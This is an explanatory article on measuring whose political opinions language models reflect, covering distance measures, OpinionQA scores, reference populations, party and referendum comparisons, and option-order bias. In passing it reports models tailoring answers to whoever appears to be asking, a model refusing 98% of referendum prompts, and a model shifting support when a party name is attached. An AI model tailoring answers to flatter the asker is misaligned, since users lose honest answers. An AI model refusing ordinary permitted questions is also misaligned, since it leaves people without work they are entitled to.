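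A model that gave each option 25% would score higher than both, with gaps of 0.15, 0.20 and 0.15 and a score of 0.833. Always giving the second option, which only 30% of the group chose, would score 0.733, also higher than always giving the most popular answer. This is because the single answer with the smallest Wasserstein distance from the group's answers is their median, here the second option.

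The worst possible model for this group, which always picks the fourth option, would still score 0.333. In practice, scores therefore fall in a narrower range than 0 to 1, and a difference of a few hundredths can be meaningful.

A second measure can break the tie between the modal model and the reversed model. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) reports both the Wasserstein distance and how often a model's most likely option is also the group's most common one. On the second measure, the modal model in this example would match the group and the reversed model would not. Entropy, which measures the spread of a model's answers, would also distinguish the modal model from the group.

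### Other distances

*Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how badly distribution q predicts answers that really come from distribution p:

KL(p‖q) = Σ_k p_k log₂(p_k / q_k).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the group's answers, p, to the model's answers, q, is infinite whenever q gives zero probability to an option that someone in the group chose. It also depends on the direction of the comparison. For the modal model, which always gives the group's most common answer, the divergence is infinite from the group to the model but 1.32 bits from the model to the group.

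*Jensen–Shannon distance* avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, m = ½(p + q). It is the square root of ½KL(p‖m) + ½KL(q‖m), and with base-2 logarithms it ranges from 0 to 1. The measures compare as follows for the group in the example, with KL divergence taken from the group to the model.

| Model's answers | Alignment score | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon distance | KL divergence |
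|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% for each option | 0.833 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Always the second option | 0.733 | 0.70 | 0.70 | infinite |
| Always the first (modal) option | 0.667 | 0.60 | 0.63 | infinite |
| Reversed split | 0.667 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Always the fourth option | 0.333 | 0.90 | 0.87 | infinite |

A closer match gives a higher alignment score and lower values on the other three measures. The reversed model is closer to the group than the modal model is on both total variation and Jensen–Shannon distance. Both distances are larger for the modal model because it leaves three options empty, and neither accounts for the reversed model moving most people to the other end of the scale.

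Wasserstein distance makes little sense when the options have no order, as with a list of religions. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025), which extends OpinionQA's score, therefore uses Jensen–Shannon distance for unordered options and Wasserstein for ordered ones. *Reading Between the Tokens* (2026) divides voters' characteristics in the same way, treating gender as unordered and income as ordered. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) uses total variation for unordered questions, which pairs well with Wasserstein distance because the two are equal if every option is one step from every other. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) averages Wasserstein and Jensen–Shannon distance, which makes it harder to tell which kind of error a model is making.

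The choice of distance measure can change the conclusion. Grief-Albert and colleagues had three base models simulate the public and six named groups, which gave 21 comparisons with human answers. The models came closer to the human answers than an equal split across the answer options did in 20 comparisons by Wasserstein distance, but in only 11 by total variation.

### The first results

The table gives the default scores for some of the groups, for three of the nine models that Santurkar and colleagues tested. All three are OpenAI models from before 2023. Ada and davinci are base models, and text-davinci-003 is tuned.

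| Group | ada | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.833 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.807 | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| Less than high school | 0.835 | 0.801 | 0.684 |
| Postgraduate | 0.800 | 0.775 | 0.716 |
| Aged 18–29 | 0.828 | 0.795 | 0.700 |
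| Aged 65 or over | 0.800 | 0.770 | 0.698 |

The columns show the size of the shift described at the start, toward liberal, wealthier and better-educated groups. AI21 Labs' tuned model scored much like the base models, so not every kind of tuning produces this shift.

Text-davinci-003, the tuned model, matched liberals better than it matched the other ideological groups, but davinci matched liberals better still, by 0.774 to 0.721. The tuned model scored lower than davinci for every group in the table. It looks liberal because its score was lower by only 0.053 for liberals, compared with 0.111 for the very conservative. Ranking liberals as a model's closest group therefore doesn't show that the model represents liberal opinion well.

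Ada has the highest score in every row, although it had only 350 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with 175 billion for each of the other two. This result is suspect partly because answers spread nearly evenly across the options can score well without reflecting any knowledge of the group.

Santurkar and colleagues repeated the test with the answer options in random order. The scores against the whole US public were then 0.814 for ada, 0.804 for davinci and 0.682 for text-davinci-003. text-davinci-003 still matched liberals (0.708) better than very conservative people (0.639). When prompts named a group to imitate, most models matched it somewhat better, but the differences between groups persisted.

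### Human yardsticks

A score of 0.70 is hard to interpret without something to compare it with, so Santurkar and colleagues first scored each of the 60 human groups against the US public as a whole. Even the least typical group was closer to the public than any of the nine models was.

This comparison favours the groups. Each group's members are also part of the public, so their answers count on both sides. A group's distribution also averages many people's answers, which gives it a spread much like the public's. A single respondent scored in the same way would have 100% on one option for every question, as text-davinci-003 nearly did, and would lose points for it. The result therefore shows that the models represented the public less well than any group did, but not that their views were more unusual than an individual American's.

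The other way to interpret a model's score is to compare it with the score between two groups known to disagree. In their policy brief, Santurkar and colleagues write that most of the models were about as far from the public as Democrats are from Republicans on climate change, or agnostics from Orthodox Christians on abortion. This helps readers judge the size of the gap, but it compares a model's average over all topics with two groups' disagreement on one. The abortion comparison is also narrow, since OpinionQA has only four questions in that category.

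Equal shares for every option give a third reference point, one that needs no human group. Grief-Albert and colleagues' questions all have four options, so dividing their Wasserstein distances by 3 and subtracting from 1 gives scores on OpinionQA's scale. Averaged over the public and the six named groups, equal shares score 0.806. The three base models score between 0.848 and 0.862, and their tuned versions between 0.766 and 0.809. A score of 0.8 therefore sounds high but can be no better than ignoring the question. (Claude Opus 4.6, which stated percentages instead of giving interview answers, scores 0.911.)

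### Collapse onto the modal answer

Text-davinci-003's low scores could mean that it held unusual opinions or that it gave common opinions with too little variation. To find out which, Santurkar and colleagues sharpened each ideological group's distribution until nearly all of it was on the group's most common answer. They used the temperature formula from the previous section with τ = 0.001, which raises each share to the power of 1,000 before rescaling. A 40–30–20–10 split becomes 100–0–0–0.

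On contentious topics, text-davinci-003 was closer to the sharpened distributions of liberals and moderates than to their real ones. None of the other models did this to the same degree.

Later models still vary their answers very little. When Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer repeatedly as the same invented respondent, given only a short description, the average entropy of its answers was 9% of the maximum. A real individual might also repeat an answer, but the people who fit such a description would not all agree.

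The most extreme case comes from *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), which asked models to predict how people in 12 countries answered the World Values Survey. One question asks respondents to rate, from 1 to 10, how justifiable it is for a man to beat his wife. The researchers further trained Tulu 3, an openly available model, on the survey, and it predicted "never justifiable" for all 1,544 respondents. GPT-4o, without that training, also predicted a single answer for everyone.

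Whether such collapse matters depends on the question. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* found that models lost most of the human spread on a question with near-unanimous answers but were still right about 88–90% of the time. On a culturally sensitive question, the model that predicted individual answers more accurately kept less of the spread. The trained Tulu model predicted 52.3% of answers correctly and kept 53% of the human spread, while Qwen 3.5 9B, another open model, predicted only 9.9% correctly but kept 68% of the spread.

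### Older people and mixed topics

Santurkar and colleagues list people over 65 and widowed people among the groups that all nine models matched poorly. They note that almost none of the annotators on an earlier OpenAI project were over 65. But the age gap was larger in the base models, which had no annotators, so a shortage of older annotators can't be the main explanation. Ada, a base model, scored 0.828 for people aged 18–29 and 0.800 for those over 65. Text-davinci-003 scored 0.700 and 0.698, though the gap grew to 0.017 when the options were in random order.

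Newer models can do much better with older people when the prompt names the group and asks for percentages. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025), Claude 3.5 scored 92.1 out of 100 for people over 65 and 92.5 for people aged 18–29. The small OLMo 2 7B scored 62.1 and 68.9. These scores suggest that at least some models can estimate older Americans' answers about as well as younger Americans', but they don't measure the models' default opinions because the prompts name a group.

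A model's closest group can also change from one topic to another. Santurkar and colleagues' *consistency* score measures how often it stays the same. For political ideology, they find the group that the model matches best on average over 23 topics, then calculate the share of topics on which that group comes first. They do the same for income, religion and the other characteristics, and average the results to get a score from 0 to 1.

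The consistency scores ranged from 0.388 for text-ada-001, a small tuned model, to 0.622 for ada. Text-davinci-003 scored 0.575. So even the most consistent model switched to a different group on more than a third of topics. But the measure considers only which group a model matches best, not how close the other groups are. Text-davinci-003's overall scores for the two highest income bands were 0.705 and 0.708, so a small difference on a few questions could change which came first. Some of the apparent inconsistency probably comes from models switching between groups they match almost equally well.

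### Current models

The leftward lean has persisted across several generations of models. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave 1,540 Pew questions to six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each question, they measured the Wasserstein distance from the model's answer to the answers of Democratic-leaning respondents and to those of Republican-leaning respondents. Every model was closer to the Democratic-leaning respondents on 57–63% of all questions, and on 75–82% of the 293 questions that divided the parties most.

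These percentages count questions and don't measure how close the match was. A model that was slightly nearer to Democrats on 60% of questions would get the same result as one that was much nearer on 60%. Törnberg and Schimmel also found that the lean depended heavily on what the model was told about who was asking, so these percentages describe answers to prompts that don't say who is asking.

*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) uses OpinionQA's own score, so its results can be compared more closely with those from 2023. Before any further training, GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 for Democrats and 0.662 for Republicans, a difference of 0.047. Text-davinci-003 had scored 0.718 and 0.679, a difference of 0.039. By this measure, GPT-4.1 was no closer to either party, though it is a much more capable model.

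### Differences between groups

All of these scores compare a model with one group at a time. A model could score well for every group while getting the differences between groups wrong, for example by portraying older people in one country as more religious than younger people when the survey shows the opposite. da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, separate three things that a single score combines or leaves out.

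They use World Values Survey questions on happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust in other people. They divide respondents into as many as 687 small groups by country, survey year, sex, age, education, employment and marital status, and ask a model to answer as a member of each. *Accuracy* is the average alignment score over these groups. *Adaptability* compares the typical distance between two groups in the model's answers with the typical distance in the survey. It is 1 if the two distances are equal and 0.5 if the model's is half or double the survey's. *Structure* is a rank correlation that shows whether the pairs of groups that differ most in the survey also differ most in the model's answers, with negative correlations counted as 0.

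The overall score is the cube root of accuracy, adaptability and structure multiplied together, so a very low value on any one of them lowers it sharply. With accuracy at 0.83, adaptability at a perfect 1 and structure at 0.06, the score would be 0.37, while an ordinary average would be 0.63.

Those accuracy and structure figures are close to what da Silva and colleagues found. They tested 164 combinations of model version (including GPT-5.6 Terra), question and elicitation method. Median accuracy was about 0.83 and median structure about 0.06. Structure was the weakest of the three parts in 159 combinations. Some models produced differences between groups at least as large as the real ones, but assigned them to the wrong groups.

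Models do better when the groups are few and politically distinct. Grief-Albert and colleagues ran a similar rank correlation on economic questions for six groups, including Democrats, Republicans, the very liberal and the very conservative. The correlation was between 0.61 and 0.75 for base models and between 0.35 and 0.59 for tuned ones. Six groups give only 15 pairs, and several pairs compare left with right, which is probably the easiest difference for a model to reproduce. A good result for Democrats and Republicans is therefore weak evidence that the same model can tell, say, married people from widowed people in one country.

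## Choosing the people the model is compared with

Suppose a model supports a tax on second homes, a left-wing policy, in 60% of its answers, and that the tax is supported by 45% of a country's adults, 60% of those who voted in the last election and 70% of those who use the chatbot built on the model. The model is then 15 points to the left of adults, level with voters and 10 points to the right of its own users. Its alignment scores with the three groups are 0.85, 1.00 and 0.90.

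The model gave the same answers in all three comparisons. "Left-leaning" and "representative" describe a relation between a model and a reference population, so neither word means much until we know the population. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* avoids the phrase "political bias" for this reason. In statistics, a bias is a distance from the true value, and nobody has defined a true value for political neutrality.

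The usual reference populations suit different claims.

| Reference population | Claim it can support | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| National adults | The model is to the left or right of the public | People the poll missed, and minorities within the average |
| Voters | The model differs from the people who decide elections | Everyone who doesn't or can't vote |
| Demographic groups | The model is closer to some kinds of people than to others | Disagreement within each group, and overlap between groups |
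| Countries | The model is closer to one nation's answers than to another's | Differences between people in the same country |
| Legislators | The model votes like one wing of a parliament | Party discipline, and gaps between politicians and their voters |
| Party positions | The model's answers resemble a party's programme | How many people support the party |
| Referendum results | The model sides with the majority on a real decision | Non-voters, and the size of the losing side |
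| The product's users | Users get answers close to their own views | Other people whom the product affects |

### Congress, the Supreme Court and voters

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* compared 43 models with three American populations. The models voted on 1,221 bills and resolutions that had come before Congress since 2007, decided 1,749 Supreme Court cases and answered 46 policy questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a survey with 60,000 respondents. For each population, the researchers placed models and people on a common scale based on how similar their answers were.

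Compared with members of Congress, the models looked moderate on the main partisan dimension and liberal on a second one that roughly tracks civil rights. On the scale built from Supreme Court cases, every model was to the left of the moderate conservatives John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy. Yet most models agreed about equally often with justices appointed by Democratic and Republican presidents, because many cases end unanimously or nearly so. Compared with voters, every model was on the Democratic side. Several were more liberal than the average strong Democrat, and even the most conservative were more liberal than the average woman in the survey.

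The role and the task changed along with the reference population. The prompts told the models to act as a member of the House, a justice or a voter, and voting on a bill or deciding a court case is a different task from answering a poll question. Dropping the role-play left most of the survey answers unchanged, but no such check can remove the difference between the tasks.

For the survey results, the researchers set the average strong Democrat on each issue at 0 and the average strong Republican at 1. The median voter was near 0.30, so a model at 0.40 would be to the left of the midpoint between the two camps but to the right of the median voter. Most of the models' positions were too far left for the choice between these two reference points to matter. About half were more liberal than the average strong Democrat, and only about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican.

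### Who is in the sample, and when

Even a comparison with the whole public depends on whether the pollster weights the responses. In the earlier example, people under 30 are 20% of the public but only 10% of a poll's respondents. If 80% of them support a left-wing policy and 50% of everyone else does, support is 56% with weighting and 53% without it. A model at 55% would be to the right of the public if the comparison uses the weighted figure, but to the left if it uses the unweighted one.

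Weights can't add people whom a survey never approaches. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) used the European Social Survey, which covers people aged 15 and over who live in private households. That leaves out prisoners, residents of care homes and homeless people.

Opinions also change after a survey ends. Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoCulture*, collected 10,360 pairs of weighted survey results, each pair covering the same question in the same country in two different years. In France, 46.5% of people agreed in 2010 that the public worried too much about the environment and too little about prices and jobs, but only 17.4% agreed in 2020. A model that agreed in 30% of its answers would have been greener than the French public of 2010 but less green than that of 2020.

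Shifts that large are unusual. About a quarter of the pairs moved by 0.03 or less and 21% by 0.10 or more, measured as 1 minus the alignment score. But the most common answer can stay the same even when opinions change a lot. The share of Bangladeshis who called army rule "very bad" fell from 70.1% in 1996 to 38.9% in 2018, though "very bad" was still the most common answer. The alignment score between the two years' answers is only about 0.75.

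Putting the year in the prompt doesn't solve the problem. Saha and colleagues asked six models, including GPT-5.4, to predict the answers for both years. Among pairs with at least a moderate shift, the predictions for both years were closer to the real answers from a single year in 80–87% of cases. OpinionQA's polls date from 2017 to 2021, so a 2026 model's answers may differ from them partly because Americans have changed their minds.

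### Comparing countries

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended OpinionQA's approach to other countries. Its dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. The researchers put the questions to one Anthropic model, recorded the probability it gave each option, and compared these probabilities with the answers from each country. They measured similarity as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, averaged over questions.

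By default, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Naming a country in the prompt moved the answers toward those of people in that country, but translating the question did not reliably do so. Durmus and colleagues think the default is probably due to training on mostly English text and on feedback mostly from North Americans, but they did not test this by training models on other data. When they varied the amount of human feedback training, they were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled.

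A model's answers can be closest to those of people in one country and still leave out much of what they think. One question asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%. The United States was the closest of these three countries, but 41.2% of Americans chose that answer, compared with 48.7% of people in Turkey and 83.1% in Russia.

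Another weakness of the ranking is that Pew does not ask every question in every country, so two countries' scores can rest on different questions. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, used a common set of 144 questions from the World Values Survey. They tested eight models, although their text says seven, and asked the models to state percentages instead of reading the probabilities they assigned to each option. Their formula, like GlobalOpinionQA's, counts every respondent equally, without survey weights.

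No model scored equally well for every country. GPT-5 had the highest average alignment score across countries, 0.862. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored 0.897 for the United States and 0.895 for Chile, but 0.788 for Myanmar and 0.786 for Egypt, and China was not among its best matches.

Some countries are easier to match than others, so Liu and colleagues also calculated how well the average of all the human answers matched each country. DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as this average for the United States, better for some other developed countries, and worse for most countries. It had high raw scores for Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia, but the human average matched all three better.

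Liu and colleagues suggest that the average human opinion might be the ideal target, but there is more than one such average. Counting every country equally gives Uruguay as much influence as China, while counting every person equally lets a few very large countries dominate. Wightman and colleagues faced the same choice in Europe and chose not to weight countries by population, so that the largest would not drive the results. They did weight respondents within each country to correct for who had answered.

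### People within a country

Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that averaging a country's answers ignores disagreement within it. Wightman and colleagues measured how much that matters by comparing ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with 50,116 individuals in 29 European countries and Israel. Each model answered every question 20 times, and its most frequent answer counted as its position. To score a model against one person on one question, the researchers divided the gap between the two answers by the number of options and subtracted the result from 1.

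Averaged over the ten models, the best-matched country, Sweden, scored 0.090 higher than the worst-matched, Bulgaria. Personal characteristics produced smaller gaps. The largest was for religion, where Protestants scored 0.051 higher than Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians. People with more education and more comfortable incomes also scored higher, much as in the American results for OpenAI's early tuned models.

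The countries might have differed only because some have more graduates or fewer religious people. To test this, Wightman and colleagues reweighted every country to have roughly the same mix of people. The differences between countries hardly shrank. For Claude Opus 4.6, the standard deviation of the country averages fell from 0.0315 to 0.0294.

Depending on the model, a person's country alone explained between 7% and 28% of the variation in individual scores, at least about as much as 15 personal characteristics together. Country and characteristics combined explained between 28% and 43%, which left more than half of the variation unexplained. For most models, country mattered much less on the 21 questions about personal values than on the full set, which included political topics. A statement such as "the model matches Swedes" therefore describes an average over very different people, and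 it depends on which questions they were asked.

High scores in this study also need careful interpretation. The two highest-scoring models, Claude Opus 4.7 (0.745) and Mistral Large (0.708), both tended to choose the midpoint of the answer scale, which is never more than about half the scale away from anyone's answer.

### Party positions

Voting advice websites supply the official positions of parties, which are public and easy to compare with a model's answers. Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, gave openly available models the 38 statements from the Wahl-O-Mat for Germany's 2025 election. They imagined a parliament in which each party's seats were proportional to its agreement with the model, then calculated

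θ = Σ pᵢnᵢ / Σ nᵢ,

where nᵢ is a party's number of seats and pᵢ its position in the chamber. The Left is at −1, the Social Democrats at −0.5, the Greens at 0, the Christian Democrats at 0.5 and the far-right AfD at 1.

Every model scored to the left of zero, and the larger models scored further left than the smaller ones. Zero is where a model that agreed equally with all five parties would score, and it is also where the Greens sit. The parliament that Germans elected scored to the right of zero, so the models were further from the parliament than from zero. Exler and colleagues note that an election can change a model's score without any change in the model.

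Comparing a model with party positions also gives a small party's programme as much weight as a large one's. A model's answers can match the programme of a party that few people vote for, and voters often agree with only part of their party's programme.

### The Swiss questionnaire and the Swiss referendums

Switzerland has both a detailed questionnaire and a record of what voters decided. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) found that where language models appear to stand depends on which of the two is used.

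The questionnaire came from Smartvote, a Swiss voting advice website, and had 75 questions for the 2023 parliamentary election. Respondents choose "yes" (100), "rather yes" (75), "rather no" (25) or "no" (0). Barmettler dropped eight budget questions and compared 66 models with 184 elected members of the National Council, the lower house. The score for a model m and a party p was

100 × (1 − mean of (aₘ − aₚ)² / 100²),

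where aₘ and aₚ are their answers to the same question.

From left to right, the six main parties are the Social Democrats, the Greens, the Green Liberals, the Centre, the Liberals and the Swiss People's Party. All 66 models were in a narrow area to the left of the parliament's average. Their answers generally matched the Social Democrats and Greens most and the Swiss People's Party least, although many models matched the Green Liberals most.

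Barmettler then asked nine leading models to vote on 48 national referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026. The main prompt contained the short German summary from the government's official booklet, and the model had to answer yes or no. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of these prompts, which left eight models. Each model's agreement with a party was the share of referendums on which it voted as the party officially recommended.

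On the referendums, the models agreed most with the Centre and the Liberals. They agreed with the Centre 22 percentage points more than with the Social Democrats, whereas on the questionnaire they agreed with the Social Democrats 4 points more than with the Centre. Barmettler also calculated a rank correlation between the parties' left-right order and each model's agreement with them, which is negative when agreement falls toward the right. It rose for all eight models, from an average of −0.77 on the questionnaire to +0.34 on the referendums, though none of the referendum correlations was statistically significant by itself.

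Barmettler concludes that models favour progressive principles but give cautious, centrist answers on concrete policies. The ranking clearly changed, but several other things changed along with the type of question.

Smartvote's questionnaire is fairly concrete. The site's profile of Claudia Bodmer-Furrer, a candidate for the Centre, shows a question about raising the retirement age to 67 and another about a pension reform that would lower a payout rate from 6.8% to 6%. The Swiss Federal Audit Office lists a trade union's campaign against the same reform in the referendum of 22 September 2024. The Smartvote prompts included arguments for and against each proposal, but the main referendum prompts did not. Comparing a model's answers about the same reform in both formats would be a better test than comparing 67 questions with 48 different ones.

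The answer scale also changed, from four answers to two. Such a change can reverse the order of the parties, although Barmettler argues that it can't. Suppose a model answers "rather yes" to two questions. One party answers "rather no" to both, and another answers "rather yes" to the first and "no" to the second. The questionnaire's formula gives the first party 75 and the second about 72. If we count only yes and no, the model agrees with the first party on neither question and with the second on one. This example doesn't show that the scale caused the Swiss reversal, and Barmettler says elsewhere that he can't fully separate the effect of the scale from a real change in behaviour. Rescoring the Smartvote answers as yes or no would help to separate them.

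The reference population changed too, from individual members' answers to official party recommendations, which are a plain yes or no even when a party's members are divided. Even on the questionnaire, which parties were closest to the models depends on how closeness is measured. The models' question-by-question agreement was highest with the Social Democrats and Greens, but on a map that Barmettler drew from the members' answers, they were nearest to the Green Liberals and the Centre. On the map, then, the models were already near the centre before they were asked about any referendum. The map's two dimensions capture 66.8% of the variation among members, so neighbours on it can still disagree on many questions.

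Some models' tendency to vote no explains part of the result. Grok voted yes on 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral on 8, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. Left-wing parties recommended change more often, so a model that rejects nearly everything will disagree with them more. But the other six models shifted in the same direction, even though none of them differed significantly from an even split between yes and no.

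Memorised results may also have influenced the models' answers. GPT-5.4 matched the outcome of 47 of the 48 votes. Barmettler replies that remembering who won doesn't determine which party a model's answers match, but it does favour parties that win often. In the 11 referendums of 2022, the Liberals, Green Liberals and Centre recommended the winning side 7 times, and the Social Democrats, Greens and Swiss People's Party 6 times (Schaub, 2022). A model that repeated the 2022 results would look centrist, but its agreement with the first three parties would be only 9 percentage points higher than with the other three. That is much less than the 22-point gap between the Centre and the Social Democrats.

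Barmettler also compared votes held before and after each model's release and found no significant drop in how often the model matched the outcome. The test is weak because the two models he describes had only eight votes each after release. Llama's match rate fell from 75% to 62.5%, and Command A's fell from 80% to 75%.

Some models' answers depended on the language of the question. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in German, French, Italian and Romansh on 97.9% of the proposals, while Mistral did so on 50%. Mistral answered yes to 17% of the proposals in German and to 82% of those it answered in Romansh, where it refused 42% of the time. The differences between German and French answers did not follow the real voting gap between German-speaking and French-speaking cantons, so asking in French did not bring the answers closer to those of French-speaking voters.

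Referendum results also have limits as a point of comparison. Average turnout in Swiss popular votes in 2023 was 42.5%, according to the Swiss Federal Statistical Office, so the results leave out most eligible citizens. They also leave out residents who can't vote. The winning side's share in the 48 referendums ranged from 50.4% to 84.1%. A model that sides with a 50.4% majority counts as matching the public, although it disagrees with almost half of those who voted.

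Matching outcomes can also be easy. Grok matched 29 of the 48 results while voting no almost every time. Between 1848 and 2024, voters accepted 26 popular initiatives (proposals that citizens put on the ballot by collecting signatures) and rejected 208.

### Votes in parliament

If concrete decisions made models centrist, they should vote like centrists on parliamentary motions. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,701 Dutch motions, 10,584 Norwegian ones and 2,480 Spanish ones. They gave the models only the part of each motion that asks for action, since the preamble often contains persuasive language, and told them to vote for or against. On the Spanish motions, the models could also abstain.

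In all three countries, the models agreed most with parties of the left and least with those of the right. In the Netherlands, for example, they agreed often with the Socialist Party and the alliance of Greens and Labour, and least with the far-right PVV and Forum for Democracy. The models were older and mostly small, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, so we can't infer from these results how today's leading models would vote. But the results do show that giving a model a concrete proposal is not enough to make it centrist.

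Chen and colleagues also converted the votes into positions on two 0-to-10 scales that political scientists use for European parties, one economic and one cultural. They fitted a regression to the votes of parties with known positions and applied it to the models' votes. The Dutch results again depended on the measure. On the cultural scale, the progressive parties scored between 1 and 2, but the models scored around 5 or 6, closer to the Christian Democrats. A model whose votes follow no party's usual pattern may score near the middle of these scales without being moderate on any issue.

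Agreement with a party's votes also depends on how often the model supports proposals. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025), two large models with no assigned role supported 43 of 47 proposals, and a smaller one supported 46. Their votes were closest to those of the centre-left Socialists and Democrats and the liberal Renew group. But a model that supports everything will appear close to whichever groups vote yes most often, whatever the proposals contain. If Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish left-wing parties supported more motions than right-wing ones, the same tendency could have raised the models' agreement with the left in those countries.

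Chen and colleagues' second experiment is less open to this objection because it compares each model with itself. They presented the same motion with and without the name of a party that had supposedly proposed it, and measured the change in the model's support. In all three countries, GPT-4o mini became less supportive when a right-wing party was named, so it was responding to the party's name as well as the proposal. An ordinary comparison of votes, with no party names in the prompt, would not detect this effect.

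### The people who use the product

A company may care most about whether its users find the answers close to their own views. Outsiders rarely know who those users are or what they think, and general internet use is a poor substitute for that information. In Wightman and colleagues' European data, the models relatively closely matched both the people who spent the most time online and those who spent the least.

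Even a perfect survey of users would leave out other people the model affects. For instance, a company that uses a language model to moderate posts applies the model's judgments to people who may never have used a chatbot.

### Groups that disagree

No single set of answers can match two groups that disagree. In Pew's abortion poll, 84% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans gave a "legal" answer. A model that gave a "legal" answer 84% of the time would match Democrats and be 48 points from Republicans. Lowering that share toward 36% would bring the model closer to Republicans but take it further from Democrats, and at 60% it would be 24 points from both.

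The alignment score puts a limit on how well a model can do. The Wasserstein distance between two groups is never more than the distance from the first group to the model plus the distance from the model to the second. For a model M and groups G and H, it follows that

A(M, G) + A(M, H) ≤ 1 + A(G, H).

If we reduce the abortion question to "legal" or not, the two parties score 0.52 when compared with each other. A model's scores for the two parties can then total at most 1.52, so at least one must be 0.76 or lower.

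A model can still match every group worse than the disagreement between groups requires. GPT-4.1's OpinionQA scores of 0.709 for Democrats and 0.662 for Republicans add up to 1.371. The limit would fully explain those scores only if the parties scored 0.371 against each other, which would mean they disagree more over the whole questionnaire than they do on abortion. If they disagree less than that, GPT-4.1's scores are below the limit, and the parties' disagreement explains only part of the shortfall.

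### Reporting several comparisons

To compare populations fairly, researchers should keep the model's answers, the questions and the scoring method the same and change only the population. For each population, readers need to know the survey's date, whom it covered and whether it used weights. When the benchmark is a set of votes, they also need to know how often the model answered yes.

The opening example might look like this in a report. The last column gives the score for a model that answers yes half the time.

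| Reference population | Support for the tax | Model's difference | Model's score | Score for equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 45% | 15 points to the left | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Voters | 60% | none | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Users | 70% | 10 points to the right | 0.90 | 0.80 |

The model's scores for adults and users differ by only 0.05. But it matches users better than equal shares would, and matches adults worse.

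## Checking that the score describes the model and not the test

An alignment score comes from a test with a particular option order and prompt style. If changing only those details changes the score, the score partly describes the test. The letters that label the options can determine a model's answers, near-random answers can seem to represent real people, and many models adjust their answers to whoever appears to be asking.

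### Answers that follow the letter

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year. The models included GPT-2, Llama 3 and GPT-4. The questions cover facts such as a person's sex, whether they have health insurance and whether they gave birth in the past 12 months. They compared the models' answers with those of about 3.2 million Americans.

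Americans split almost evenly on the question about sex, while most answer "no" to the one about giving birth. A base model's answers were about as evenly spread on one question as on the other. The evenness depended mostly on the model's size, which suggested that the content of the questions had little effect on it.

To find the cause, the researchers showed each model the same options in different orders, always lettered A, B, C and so on from the top. They then calculated

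A-bias = P("A") − 1/k,

where k is the number of options and P("A") is the probability of choosing A, averaged over the orders. Every answer spends an equal share of the orders next to the letter A, so a model that responds only to content will choose A exactly 1/k of the time and have an A-bias of 0.

Suppose a model gives "male" a probability of 0.80 when "male" is option A and 0.30 when it is option B. Option A gets 0.80 in the first order and 0.70 in the second, for an average of 0.75 and an A-bias of 0.25. Averaging each answer's probability across the two orders gives 0.55 for "male" and 0.45 for "female", which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call the *adjusted* response. A researcher who used only one order would report that the model represents a mostly male or a mostly female population, depending on the order.

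All 43 models had a substantial A-bias. It was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, and tuned models had about as much of it as base models.

Since A normally comes first, the models could have been favouring either the letter or the position. When the researchers shuffled the two separately, they found both preferences in most questions, and the letter preference was usually stronger. They suspected that "A" gets extra probability because so many English sentences begin with it. To test this, they relabelled option B as "I", an even more common first word, and small models began to favour "I". Labelling the options with letters such as R, S and N weakened the letter preference somewhat, but the position preference grew.

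Recent models seem to depend much less on the order of the options. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) asked models such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each question 33 separate times, 12 of them with the options flipped. Listing an option first raised its share of answers by only 2.1 percentage points, and all 33 answers were the same for 82.7% of question-model pairs. But in follow-up questions, GPT-5-mini still shifted 15.8 points toward the first option in one format and 23.3 points toward the last option in another.

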